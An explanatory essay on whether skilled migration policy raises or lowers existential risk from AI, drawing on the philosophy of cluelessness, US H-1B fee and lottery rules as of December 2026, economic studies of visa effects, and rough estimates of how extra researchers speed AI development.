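# Does skilled migration raise or lower existential risk from AI, and how to decide when nobody knows

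## What it means not to know the sign of a policy's effect

Skilled migration policy is the set of rules under which a country admits foreign scientists, engineers and other highly trained workers. Those rules affect where researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) live, which companies and universities they join, and which governments have authority over their work. Some people who study AI think that very capable systems could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the probability of such an outcome. Migration rules may change this probability by moving AI researchers from one country to another. The sign of a policy's effect is whether the policy raises or lowers existential risk on balance, regardless of the size of the change.

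People who agree about the danger disagree about whether skilled migration raises or lowers it. The post *Strategic High Skill Immigration* (blog version dated 5 December 2017) argues that easier citizenship for skilled people would strengthen the countries whose institutions best reflect human values, weaken their potential rivals, and so make wars and arms races over dangerous technology less likely. It concedes that gathering the best researchers in one place could speed up dangerous technologies, and that spies and returning migrants could carry the results abroad, but says governments can counter both problems. One reader replied that bringing AI researchers to America might well reduce the chance of an arms race while making espionage easier, and could not say whether the net effect was good or bad.

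The same concern for safety also supports restriction. If extra researchers at the leading companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, a government could gain time by closing its skilled visa programmes, or by keeping visa holders out of AI work while still admitting doctors and economists. On this view, a wide lead over rivals does little good if the leader builds a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it.

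A third position is doubt. On 21 March 2024 JKM (2024), in *Talent Mobility Fund*, described a new fund that helps people use existing immigration routes, on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time). JKM suggested that more immigration might help AI governance by securing the American lead over China. A commenter objected that it might also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and leave less time for safety research, which makes them less dangerous. JKM replied that the sign might depend on how seriously companies such as OpenAI take the risks, since careful companies could use extra staff to build safe systems. JKM then discussed a separate worry, that migrants to rich countries would eat more factory-farmed meat, and ended, "Or perhaps we're just in a state of cluelessness here." In philosophy,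 cluelessness means having no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences. Another participant doubted that migration would affect AI safety much at all.

Funders have to act in the meantime. *Fund for Global Talent Mobility* (2024) reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $1.1 million for a fund that promotes existing American visa routes. Open Philanthropy files the grant under innovation policy.

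### Credence and expected value

A policy raises risk if risk is higher with the policy than in the counterfactual, which is what would happen without it. A researcher who would have moved to the same country under the old rules adds nothing to the policy's effect. Nobody observes both outcomes, so a judgement about the sign of the effect has to rest on credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

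Expected value turns credences into a verdict. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by one's credence in it and adds up the results. Take an illustrative policy, the broad policy, which gives more visas to all AI researchers. Suppose it will either lower existential risk by 2 basis points or raise it by 4, where a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. The expected change in risk depends on the credence one gives to the good outcome:

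- at 60 percent: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (+4) = +0.4 basis points
- at 70 percent: 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (+4) = −0.2 basis points

Suppose a policy will either lower risk by some amount or raise it by twice that amount. If the chance that it lowers risk is 60 percent, the policy will probably lower risk but raises it in expectation. At 70 percent, it lowers risk in expectation. The expected effect changes sign at two thirds, and very few people could explain why their own credence belongs on one side of that figure.

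The sum covers only the difference between having the policy and not having it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves stresses this in *Cluelessness* (2016), against critics who think expected value requires estimating everything that will ever follow from each option. That would be far harder, and it is unnecessary for comparing the options.

### Why remote effects do not fade or cancel

Doubt about unseen consequences is much older than AI. James Lenman gave it its best-known modern form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

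1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be.
2. According to consequentialism those effects determine what we ought to do, so if consequentialism is true we have no idea what we ought to do.
3. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide action.

It follows that consequentialism is not an adequate theory. In the standard example, a doctor centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman, which seems plainly good, but she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Greaves points out that the problem affects other moral theories too, because any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

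An act's remote effects can grow over time instead of fading. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that remote effects shrink until they no longer count, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to the outermost ripples on a pond. Greaves's counterexample is a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, delaying some strangers and hurrying others along, and those strangers do the same to more people. Some of the people affected would have conceived a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is then among the effects of helping the old lady, and the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.

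The good and bad effects of an act are unlikely to cancel out, as the theory of random walks shows. Suppose an act has many remote effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to be good or bad by one unit. Adding them up is like walking along a line and tossing a coin before each step to choose the direction. Over many such walks, the average final position is zero, but the average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is about 8 after 100 steps, about 80 after 10,000 and about 800 after a million. This distance shrinks as a share of the number of steps, which may be why cancellation sounds plausible, but it keeps growing in absolute terms and soon far exceeds the one unit of good done at the roadside. Greaves makes this point in the slides for a talk on the same material.

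Greaves accepts that nobody can justify a credence much above 50 percent that one act will in fact turn out better than the other. She denies that this worry also applies to expected value.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Her reason is that our evidence about the unforeseeable effects is symmetrical. Helping the old lady might lead, through some long chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do so just as plausibly. If we give these two possibilities the same credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the effects we can foresee settle the comparison. In this situation, called simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, although they almost certainly will not cancel in fact.

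Lenman had anticipated this kind of reply, which relies on a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities with equal evidence behind them deserve equal credence. Without limits, the rule contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf where each book has a cover of a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, which suggests a credence of one half in red. It is also either red, green, blue, yellow or something else, which suggests one fifth. Greaves grants that the unlimited rule is false but thinks some narrower version must be true. Everyone uses one for a coin they know nothing about. Medical statisticians use one when they start analysing a trial from a "flat" prior, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor about what a test result means. Philosophers have not yet stated the narrower rule exactly.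 Still, it is hard to see what could justify a 90 percent credence that moving the hand, rather than keeping it still, leads to the hurricane.

Complex cluelessness has a different structure. In Greaves's account it arises between two acts when:

- there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be much better;
- there are also some reasons to think this of the other act;
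- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because of one well-measured effect, the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population. The survivors have children of their own, and lower child mortality affects how many children other parents choose to have. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people, and serious arguments that it has too few. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services might weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. In the slides, Greaves estimates roughly that a $3,000 donation saves one child, which is worth about 60 years of healthy life. The side effects almost certainly add up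 to more than that, but their sign is unknown.

The case for overpopulation and the case for underpopulation rest on different facts, so they are not symmetrical. Finding both inconclusive does not by itself justify a credence of 50 percent in each.

Migration policy also involves some simple cluelessness. An official's decision on a visa changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might grow up to cause or prevent a catastrophe. Since this is equally true of approval and refusal, these effects cancel out when we compare expected values.

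The arguments about AI do not cancel out. Admitting more researchers to the leading country plausibly speeds up its work, and there is no equally plausible argument that turning researchers away speeds it up by as much. Advocates of admission argue instead that a country with a secure lead would be under less pressure to cut corners. Weighing the two effects requires knowing how many months of lost preparation a given reduction in that pressure would make up for, and there is no accepted way to work this out. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* adds several more considerations that are hard to compare. It counts a lower chance of war in favour of its policy, and it lists among the dangers that a dictator might take over the country where most of the talent had gathered.

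Greaves includes large government decisions, such as whether to go to war or raise taxes to pay for hospitals, among the cases with this structure. A government can make such a decision without having AI in mind. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that the second Trump administration had not treated the immigration of AI talent as a strategic priority. But in less than a year the administration had taken or proposed several measures that could affect the supply of AI researchers, some for the better and some for the worse.

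### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A critic can reply that the two kinds of case differ only in degree, because evidence is almost never perfectly balanced. Helping a stranger may encourage onlookers to be kinder, and a kinder society may handle its dangers better. Or the help may make people careless, and their carelessness may spread. With some thought, one can find systematic reasons for and against any act. Complex cases would then just have more of these reasons, or stronger ones, and the right response to both kinds of case would be to settle on a best guess and calculate.

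The critic is probably right that the cases form a continuum, but the same method need not work at both ends of it. In the hurricane case, exchanging the two acts leaves the evidence unchanged, which fixes the credences. Nothing similar fixes a credence at 60 percent rather than 70 for the broad policy, yet this difference reverses the sign in the illustrative sum. Falling back on 50 percent would bring back the problem of the book covers, because the possibilities can be divided in more than one way, such as "raises risk or lowers it" or "raises it a lot, raises it a little, makes no difference, lowers it."

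Greaves considers a more radical sceptic, who says that rational people have credences, whatever their source, and should choose the act with the higher expected value. On this view cluelessness is no different from ordinary uncertainty, and there is no rational ground for discomfort about it. She allows that the sceptic may be right. But the view creates a problem for public policy, because two officials with the same evidence, one at 60 percent and the other at 70, would recommend opposite visa rules, and neither could show that the other was mistaken. The main alternative is to use every reasonable assignment of probabilities, a set known as a representor, and to prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on all of them. This is called the maximality rule.

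Greaves also raises a difficulty for her own account. Choosing a degree course, a job or a diet involves conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without distress. She infers that either would-be donors are too distressed or their distress comes from something other than her three conditions. This is rather weak evidence about migration policy, because people's calm about such choices does not give anyone a justified credence about AI risk. They may feel calm about a career because they can change it later, or because they mainly care about effects on themselves and their families, which they can estimate fairly well.

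### Unknown, unknowable, and whether it matters

Saying that nobody knows the sign of a policy's effect can mean that the sign is currently unknown, that it cannot be known, or that it cannot guide a choice. Each of these claims needs a separate argument.

*Is the sign unknown?* Someone can have a well-founded opinion about the sign without knowing it. A person with good grounds for a credence of 90 percent that the broad policy lowers risk does not know that it will, but the illustrative sum then gives an expected change of −1.4 basis points, so this person has no reason to feel stuck. Cluelessness begins when the credences one could reasonably defend lie on both sides of two thirds. The forum exchanges are weak evidence that everyone is in that position. Nobody in the thread on the Talent Mobility Fund tried to estimate the effect on AI risk, so the thread shows that its participants did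 not know the sign but gives very little evidence about what a serious attempt would find.

Nobody can know how history will actually turn out, for the reason the random walk illustrates, but research can tell us something about the expected sign. JKM tied it to how seriously the leading companies take safety, which outsiders can investigate. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* cites a historical case: the arrival of Soviet scientists after 1991 did not noticeably accelerate American science. If that is correct, we should think it less likely that new arrivals would speed up AI much. The case does not settle the matter, because the post offers more than one explanation for it, including that research money was scarcer than researchers and that other parts of the economy absorbed the newcomers. Other facts may come to light only when it is too late to use them. For example, nobody can observe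 how a government with a secure lead in very advanced AI behaves until some government has one.

Chappell argues that not knowing the sign of an act's overall effect often doesn't matter for choice. On this view, considerations that nobody can assess count neither for nor against an act, so the ones people can assess should decide. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until someone shows that a different estimate is better. Lenman had called such a benefit a drop in the ocean beside the unseen effects. Chappell replies that the strength of a reason depends on "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean". Chappell is more cautious about complex cases, and admits that when people are confident that an act has a systematic effect and unsure only of its direction, it is less obvious that they may ignore that effect.

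That caution applies fairly strongly to migration. The benefits people can assess are migrants' wages and opportunities and the gains to the economies that receive them. These may well be enough to justify a policy, but they are not effects on existential risk, so anyone who wants to lower that risk still doesn't know whether the policy would help. Chappell mentions reducing existential risk as the sort of work whose long-run expected value is clearly positive. Even someone who accepts this needs to know whether a given visa rule reduces or increases the risk.

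Being clueless is also different from facing a tie. If two visa policies were known to be equally good, a government could pick either at random, and a small advantage such as a cheaper application form would be reason enough to choose the one that had it. Under cluelessness, a small advantage isn't enough to decide the choice. In the illustrative example, credences from 60 to 70 percent give expected changes from +0.4 to −0.2 basis points, and improving the policy by a hundredth of a basis point would still leave zero well inside that range.

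More information could settle the sign of a policy's effect, and how much effort to put into finding it depends on who is choosing. Chappell suggests that a small donor with little hope of resolving such a question may reasonably ignore it, while a grant-maker who directs billions plausibly should look further. A government that sets visa rules for a country with leading AI companies has more at stake than either. It cannot avoid the question by leaving its rules alone, because the current rules also affect where researchers work, and whether keeping them raises or lowers risk is as uncertain as whether changing them would.

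## Say which migration policy is meant and where the researchers would otherwise go

Whether more skilled migration raises or lowers existential risk from AI depends on the policy. A government could issue more visas, give the existing ones to different people, lower visa fees or let foreign graduates stay longer, and each measure brings in a different group. The effect also depends on what those people would otherwise do. A researcher whom American rules keep out may go on building AI systems in another country.

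The illustrative example compares two new policies with "no change", meaning the current rules. In the United States, those rules have been unsettled since September 2025, when the president imposed a very large visa fee. He later renewed it, three federal district courts ruled on it, and the government proposed further fees that have not yet taken effect. The meaning of "no change" depends on how these disputes end.

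### American visa rules in December 2026

The H-1B is a temporary visa for jobs that require specialised knowledge, and technology companies rely on it heavily. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. An employer registers a candidate and, if a lottery picks that registration, files a full application (a petition) with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). According to National Law Review's *USCIS Reaches FY 2027 H-1B Cap* (2026), USCIS announced on 17 July 2026 that it had enough petitions to fill both quotas for the 2027 fiscal year. The cap does not apply to universities and certain other employers, or to extensions and changes of employer.

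Every H-1B registration used to have the same odds in the draw. Since the 2026 season, a job in the lowest of four official wage levels gets one entry and a job in the highest gets four (*Weighted Odds*, National Law Review, 2026). The levels compare a salary with others in the same occupation. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, objected to the draft rule because a mid-career event planner who earns more than most event planners could beat an early-career AI engineer. Kraus also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the rule would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3 percent. The objection applies less to the leading AI companies, which can usually afford top-level salaries.

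In the first season under the new system, registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H1B Visa Cap* reports that 71.5 percent of the people selected held advanced American degrees, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Neither change can be attributed to the weighting alone, because a $100,000 fee on people hired from abroad was also in force during registration.

That fee began with a presidential proclamation, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 for an H-1B, according to The Straits Times' *Second judge blocks Trump’s US$100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas*. The main events since then, in order, are:

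- **19 September 2025.** President Trump announces the fee, which takes effect two days later for twelve months.
- **December 2025.** A federal district court in Washington, D.C., rejects a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and finds the fee within the president's power over entry.
- **8 June 2026.** A federal district court in Massachusetts rules for twenty states and strikes the fee down across the country. It finds that the fee is a tax, which the president cannot impose alone, and that the agencies skipped required procedures.
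- **24 July 2026.** The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refuses to suspend the Massachusetts judgment while the government appeals, so USCIS can no longer collect the fee.
- **18 September 2026.** Trump extends the fee to 21 September 2027.
- **30 September 2026.** A federal district court in California bars the agencies from enforcing the original fee or its extension until they have gone through public notice and comment.

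In July, the First Circuit decided only whether the fee could continue while the government's appeal proceeds, although it did find that the government had not shown it was likely to win (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce has appealed its own defeat to the D.C. Circuit. The two appeals courts could disagree, which would make a Supreme Court case more likely.

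The $100,000 H-1B fee was still blocked on 4 December 2026, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). It may deter some employers anyway. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that USCIS has announced it intends to collect the payment if a court lifts the relevant order.

Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried a different legal route. In August 2026, its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, with the stated purpose of recovering some of the cost of running the immigration system. The comment period ended on 24 September, and DHS has not issued a final rule. National Law Review (2026) gives the official revenue estimate as about $8.8 billion a year. That is the fee multiplied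 by 85,000 petitions, so the estimate seems to assume that employers would still fill the whole cap.

There is some weak evidence against that assumption. Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* cites a Center for Immigration Studies count of only about 85 employers that had paid the earlier fee by February 2026. But employers could not file petitions under the 2027 cap until April, so the count leaves out the season when most companies would have had to decide whether to pay.

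### How far each rule reaches AI researchers

The two large H-1B fees would apply to different hires. If the courts revived the $100,000 fee, a university would have to pay it to hire a researcher who lives in Toronto, because the proclamation has no general exemption for universities. The university would owe nothing under the $103,265 proposal, because its petitions do not count towards the cap. A company hiring a foreign student who has just graduated from Stanford could avoid the $100,000 fee by changing the graduate's status inside the United States, but it would have to pay the $103,265 fee.

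| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main people affected | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B cap and wage-weighted lottery | In force | New H-1B workers at companies | Universities, extensions, changes of employer |
| $100,000 fee | Blocked, appeals pending | New H-1B workers abroad | People changing or extending status inside the country |
| $103,265 fee | Proposed | All new H-1B workers under the cap, including graduates already in the country | Universities, extensions, changes of employer |
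| $70,000 and $30,000 fees on work after study | Proposed | Foreign students who want to work in their field | Work that forms part of a course |

The proclamation also allows the government to exempt individuals or everyone at a particular company. An administration that wanted AI researchers could therefore let them in without changing the fee for anyone else.

For many researchers, the route into an American laboratory starts with a doctorate. Graduates can then work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and those in science and engineering can add two more years. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* argues that the $100,000 fee pushed employers towards this group because hiring them cost much less than hiring from abroad. In October 2026 DHS proposed fees for OPT too. Under the plan described in National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1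 Students* (2026), a university would pay $70,000 for a student's first period of training and $30,000 for each later one, and could pass on the cost.

DHS also tried to limit most student stays to four years, less than a doctorate normally takes. A Massachusetts court struck that rule down on 16 November 2026, as National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) reports. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to complete a doctorate and stay in the country. Of those students, 18 percent said they would definitely not have come if such a limit had applied, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. People often overstate how strongly they would react to a hypothetical rule, so the true loss would probably be smaller.

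The best-known researchers can avoid the H-1B by applying for an O-1A, a temporary visa for people with extraordinary ability. Mondaq's *The Evolving Landscape Of O-1A Visas And EB-1 Petitions* notes that the O-1A has no annual lottery. USCIS approved more than 90 percent of O-1 petitions in fiscal year 2025, according to National Law Review's *What Recent USCIS Data Means for EB-2 NIW, EB-1A Petitioners* (2026).

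Permanent residence has become harder to get. The approval rate for the EB-1A, the permanent counterpart of the O-1A, fell from 75 percent near the end of the Biden presidency to 32 percent by mid-2026. IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* describes a technology entrepreneur who was refused despite having raised more than $60 million in venture capital. Officials may have become stricter, but weaker petitions and a staff shortage could also explain the drop. A larger H-1B quota may therefore change very little for elite researchers, while an easier path to residence could affect whether they stay for a whole career.

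Suppose the broad policy adds 10,000 visas to the H-1B cap. Without a large fee, the new visas would go to many kinds of worker. If the $103,265 fee took effect first, they would go mainly to people whose employers thought them worth that much extra. Kraus reports that AI companies have offered top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the fee would hardly deter them. The fee, though meant to restrict skilled migration, could therefore increase the share of AI researchers among the people admitted.

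### Where leading researchers study and work

Kraus cites an estimate that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States. About a third come from India or China.

The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* shows how many researchers move. It classified authors whose papers NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2022. Among roughly the top 2 percent, 28 percent had first degrees from the United States and 26 percent from China, but 57 percent worked in the United States and only 12 percent in China. Among the top 20 percent, 47 percent had first degrees from China, while 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, up from 11 percent in China three years earlier.

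These figures are four years old and predate the fees and rulings since 2025. They also depend on published papers, so they may miss people at companies that keep their best work secret. But they suggest that by 2022 China was keeping or attracting many more good researchers than before, while the United States still had a large advantage among the very best.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. That is a high rate given six years of worsening relations between the two countries, but it describes people with established careers. The sample leaves out students in China who decided not to apply to American universities, and Kraus mentions research suggesting that tensions during the first Trump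 administration had already put off some Chinese researchers.

A Chinese laboratory may also need returning migrants less than people assume. Kraus treats the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as evidence that talent can make up for limited computing power, citing Hoover Institution research that found DeepSeek's core contributors comparable to OpenAI's researchers on some citation measures. The same research found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers with traceable careers had never left China to study or work. An American policy that attracts more Chinese students might take some future employees away from such a company, but it would not reach most of the company's current employees.

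### What happens after a refusal

Economists have used visa limits as natural experiments, because a change in the law or a lottery can affect otherwise similar firms differently. Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023) uses visa records and official data on American multinationals. In 2004 the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt firms that depended on the visa much more than firms that did not. Glennon compared the two groups before and after the cut, and separately compared firms with better or worse luck in later lotteries.

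Both methods showed that firms short of visas hired more people at their foreign offices and opened new ones, especially in Canada, India and China. On average, each refusal led to somewhat less than 0.5 extra jobs abroad, or about 0.9 at the most international firms. These figures count jobs and do not track individuals. A company that could not bring an engineer from Bangalore to Seattle may have hired a different engineer in Vancouver.

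A second natural experiment suggests that firms gain less from a visa. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, used tax records and patents to compare firms that won and lost in the H-1B lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years. An extra visa raised a firm's total employment moderately at most, because the new worker largely replaced someone else the firm would have employed. The study found no significant average effect on patenting.

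The two results are compatible. Doran and colleagues measured employment in the United States, so an extra job in Vancouver would not show up in their data. Their sample also included many firms with no foreign office to move work to. The average may also hide differences between firms. In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022), Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner studied only start-ups and found that those with better luck in the lottery were more likely to raise further money and later produced more patents. A young company with a few technical staff may find it much harder to replace one of them.

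Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed people instead of firms. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), they studied people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Scores in the contest measure ability before competitors choose a university or a country to work in. Among people with the same score, those from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations.

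In a later study with Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith, *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2023), they found that medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who lived elsewhere, after accounting for teenage ability. Some of this gap must come from selection, because a good score at seventeen does not show who will later love research, and those who do are more likely to seek and win places at American universities. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, but the sixfold difference should not be read as the effect of a visa.

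Marta Prato's *The Global Race for Talent* (2025) reduced this problem by using patent records to compare inventors with themselves before and after they moved between the European Union and the United States. They patented 33 percent more per year after moving, and their co-inventors at home patented 16 percent more per year once the inventor had left. Prato then built these findings into a model of economic growth, in which doubling the H-1B programme raises long-run growth in both places by about 4 percent of its existing rate. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would instead grow at 2.08 percent.

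Prato and the olympiad studies suggest that moving to America makes talented people more productive, whereas Doran and colleagues found that firms produced no more patents after winning a visa. The findings differ partly because the studies compare different things. If a firm loses the lottery and hires someone else, its output may barely change, even though the refused worker achieves much less at home. The lottery study gives little evidence about that worker. Prato's comparison is also imperfect, because people often move when their careers are already going well, so some of the 33 percent gain might have come without the move.

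### Why elite researchers may respond differently

Most H-1B workers are not AI researchers, and very few are among the people with the most influence on frontier systems. If those people number only a few hundred, an average over thousands of ordinary programmers could miss what happens to them.

Visas matter more for this group because a company may have no close substitute for somebody who has just invented a better way to train models. Losing that person would hurt the company's research as well as its hiring budget. A company can usually replace a competent programmer, which is why the companies that won the visa lottery in the study by Doran and colleagues grew so little.

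But refusal is also less likely to stop such people. They can apply for an O-1A, and their employers have the money and motivation to open an office wherever they live. So Glennon's figure of 0.9 for the most international firms is a better guess for them than the overall average, although it comes from ordinary skilled jobs. A junior researcher who has not yet published anything important is in a weaker position, and the H-1B lottery may well determine where they start their career.

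Location may matter more in AI than in most software work. A talented researcher needs computing power and colleagues who know which experiments have already failed, and companies guard both closely. Someone who moves abroad might keep access to them by staying with the same employer, but someone who has to leave the company loses them, and only a few other organisations could offer as much. The patent and olympiad studies cannot measure this, since inventors and mathematicians in general do not depend on a handful of firms.

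### Four places a refused researcher might go

The first possibility is that the researcher would otherwise do the same job for the same firm in another country, perhaps working on the same models with the same computers from London instead of San Francisco. Admitting them to the United States then adds no one to the firm or the field. It could still make them somewhat more productive, as Prato's results suggest, and it would bring them more fully under American law.

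A researcher who is not admitted to America might instead join a laboratory in a rival country. Admission then adds one person to the American side and removes one from the other, so the gap changes by two (how a larger lead affects risk is a separate question). This matters most for Chinese researchers early in their careers. People from elsewhere could also go to China, which has introduced the K visa to attract young scientists and engineers. The number of researchers who would join a rival may be fairly small, given how many established Chinese researchers stayed in America and how many of DeepSeek's had never left China.

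Many other researchers would probably go to a third country. Canada received some of the jobs in Glennon's study, and Britain has set up a £54 million fund to recruit leading researchers. In these cases, admitting a researcher to the United States moves talent between countries that mostly cooperate on security. The effect depends on which laboratory the researcher would otherwise have joined, since a laboratory with little computing power would contribute less to frontier systems.

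Finally, the researcher might otherwise leave AI or never enter it. A gifted mathematician in a poor country may take an ordinary programming job, as the olympiad evidence suggests some do. Admission then adds a whole researcher to the world's supply, so the policy affects the total amount of AI research more than in the other cases.

The effect of the illustrative broad policy depends on what the researchers it admits would otherwise have done. Suppose it brings 1,000 more AI researchers to America, of whom 300 would otherwise have worked abroad for the same firm, 150 for a laboratory in a rival country, 350 in a third country and 200 outside AI. America gains 1,000 researchers and the rival loses 150, but the world gains only 200, before allowing for changes in productivity or for other workers whom the newcomers displace. If 200 of the third-country group would have left AI instead, the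 same visas would produce a global gain of 400.

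## Estimate the effect through the speed of AI development

A policy that adds AI researchers may change existential risk by changing when very capable systems arrive. Judging this effect requires estimating how much sooner they would arrive with the extra researchers, and whether an earlier arrival makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

### How much one more researcher adds

Economists usually treat the rate of progress in a technology as depending on research effort and on how advanced the technology already is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the standard equation to AI:

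rate of progress = constant × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, for example, 4 percent more effort gives only about 2 percent faster progress. The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, a company can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and the next improvement of the same size takes more work.

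Researchers also need chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. It also cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 percent. A new researcher at a company with a fixed stock of chips takes computing time from colleagues. Nobody has yet managed to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

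OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers on what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If the two losses would be equally harmful, the answers suggest that a one percent cut in computing power would hurt these teams more than a one percent cut in staff.

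These pieces allow a rough estimate for the illustrative broad policy. Of the 1,000 researchers it brings to America, 200 are new to AI. If moving makes the other 800 a third more productive, as Prato found for inventors, they add the work of about 267 more people. Suppose also that 9,000 people worldwide work on frontier systems, that human work counts for a third of research effort, that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, and that very capable AI is otherwise five years away. Then:

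- 467 ÷ 9,000 = 5.2 percent more human work
- 5.2 ÷ 3 = 1.7 percent more research effort
- 1.7 percent of 60 months = about one month sooner

One month is probably too high, because the calculation treats research effort as constant over the five years. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading companies more than doubles each year. If research effort as a whole grew that fast, it would take about a week to grow by 1.7 percent, so the policy would give the field a head start of about a week. The example still uses the round figure of one month, and anyone who prefers a week can divide the change in risk by four.

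Averages could also understate one person's effect. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the non-profit Forethought, thinks that only a double-digit number of people may be behind the biggest advances, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If there are 50 of them, adding one enlarges the group by 2 percent. Since the O-1A is open to the group's present members, a larger H-1B quota matters mainly for people who will join later and whom officials can't yet recognise.

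### How AI's share of the research changes a migrant's contribution

AI systems now do much of the work that companies used to hire people for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's best guess that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Readers have to take that share largely on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

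A migrant saves less calendar time when AI progress is faster. If the five-year wait in the illustrative example shrank to two and a half years, the same 1.7 percent would bring the date forward by two weeks instead of a month.

METR also collected Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the strongest internal model thought on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet progress only doubled. Employees probably exaggerated somewhat, and the model was too new to have helped for most of the year, but a shortage of chips would produce a similar gap. If human work really had grown 12-fold while progress doubled, one percent more labour would speed up progress by less than 0.3 percent. METR itself saw no sign of bottlenecks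 serious enough to stop further progress, so it is far from certain that a chip shortage explains the gap.

Tadepalli's model shows how automation could make an extra person either much more or much less valuable. It treats research as many tasks that all need doing. If AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the human staff but can do only 80 percent of the tasks, one percent more people raises research output by about 0.66 percent, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which hold up everything else. This figure uses Tadepalli's central value for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Once AI can do almost every task, people just add to its labour, and one percent more people raises output by about 0.01 percent. A migrant's contribution could therefore stay large for most of the way to full automation and then fall sharply. Including the chips needed for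 experiments, which the model leaves out, would lower the 0.66 figure.

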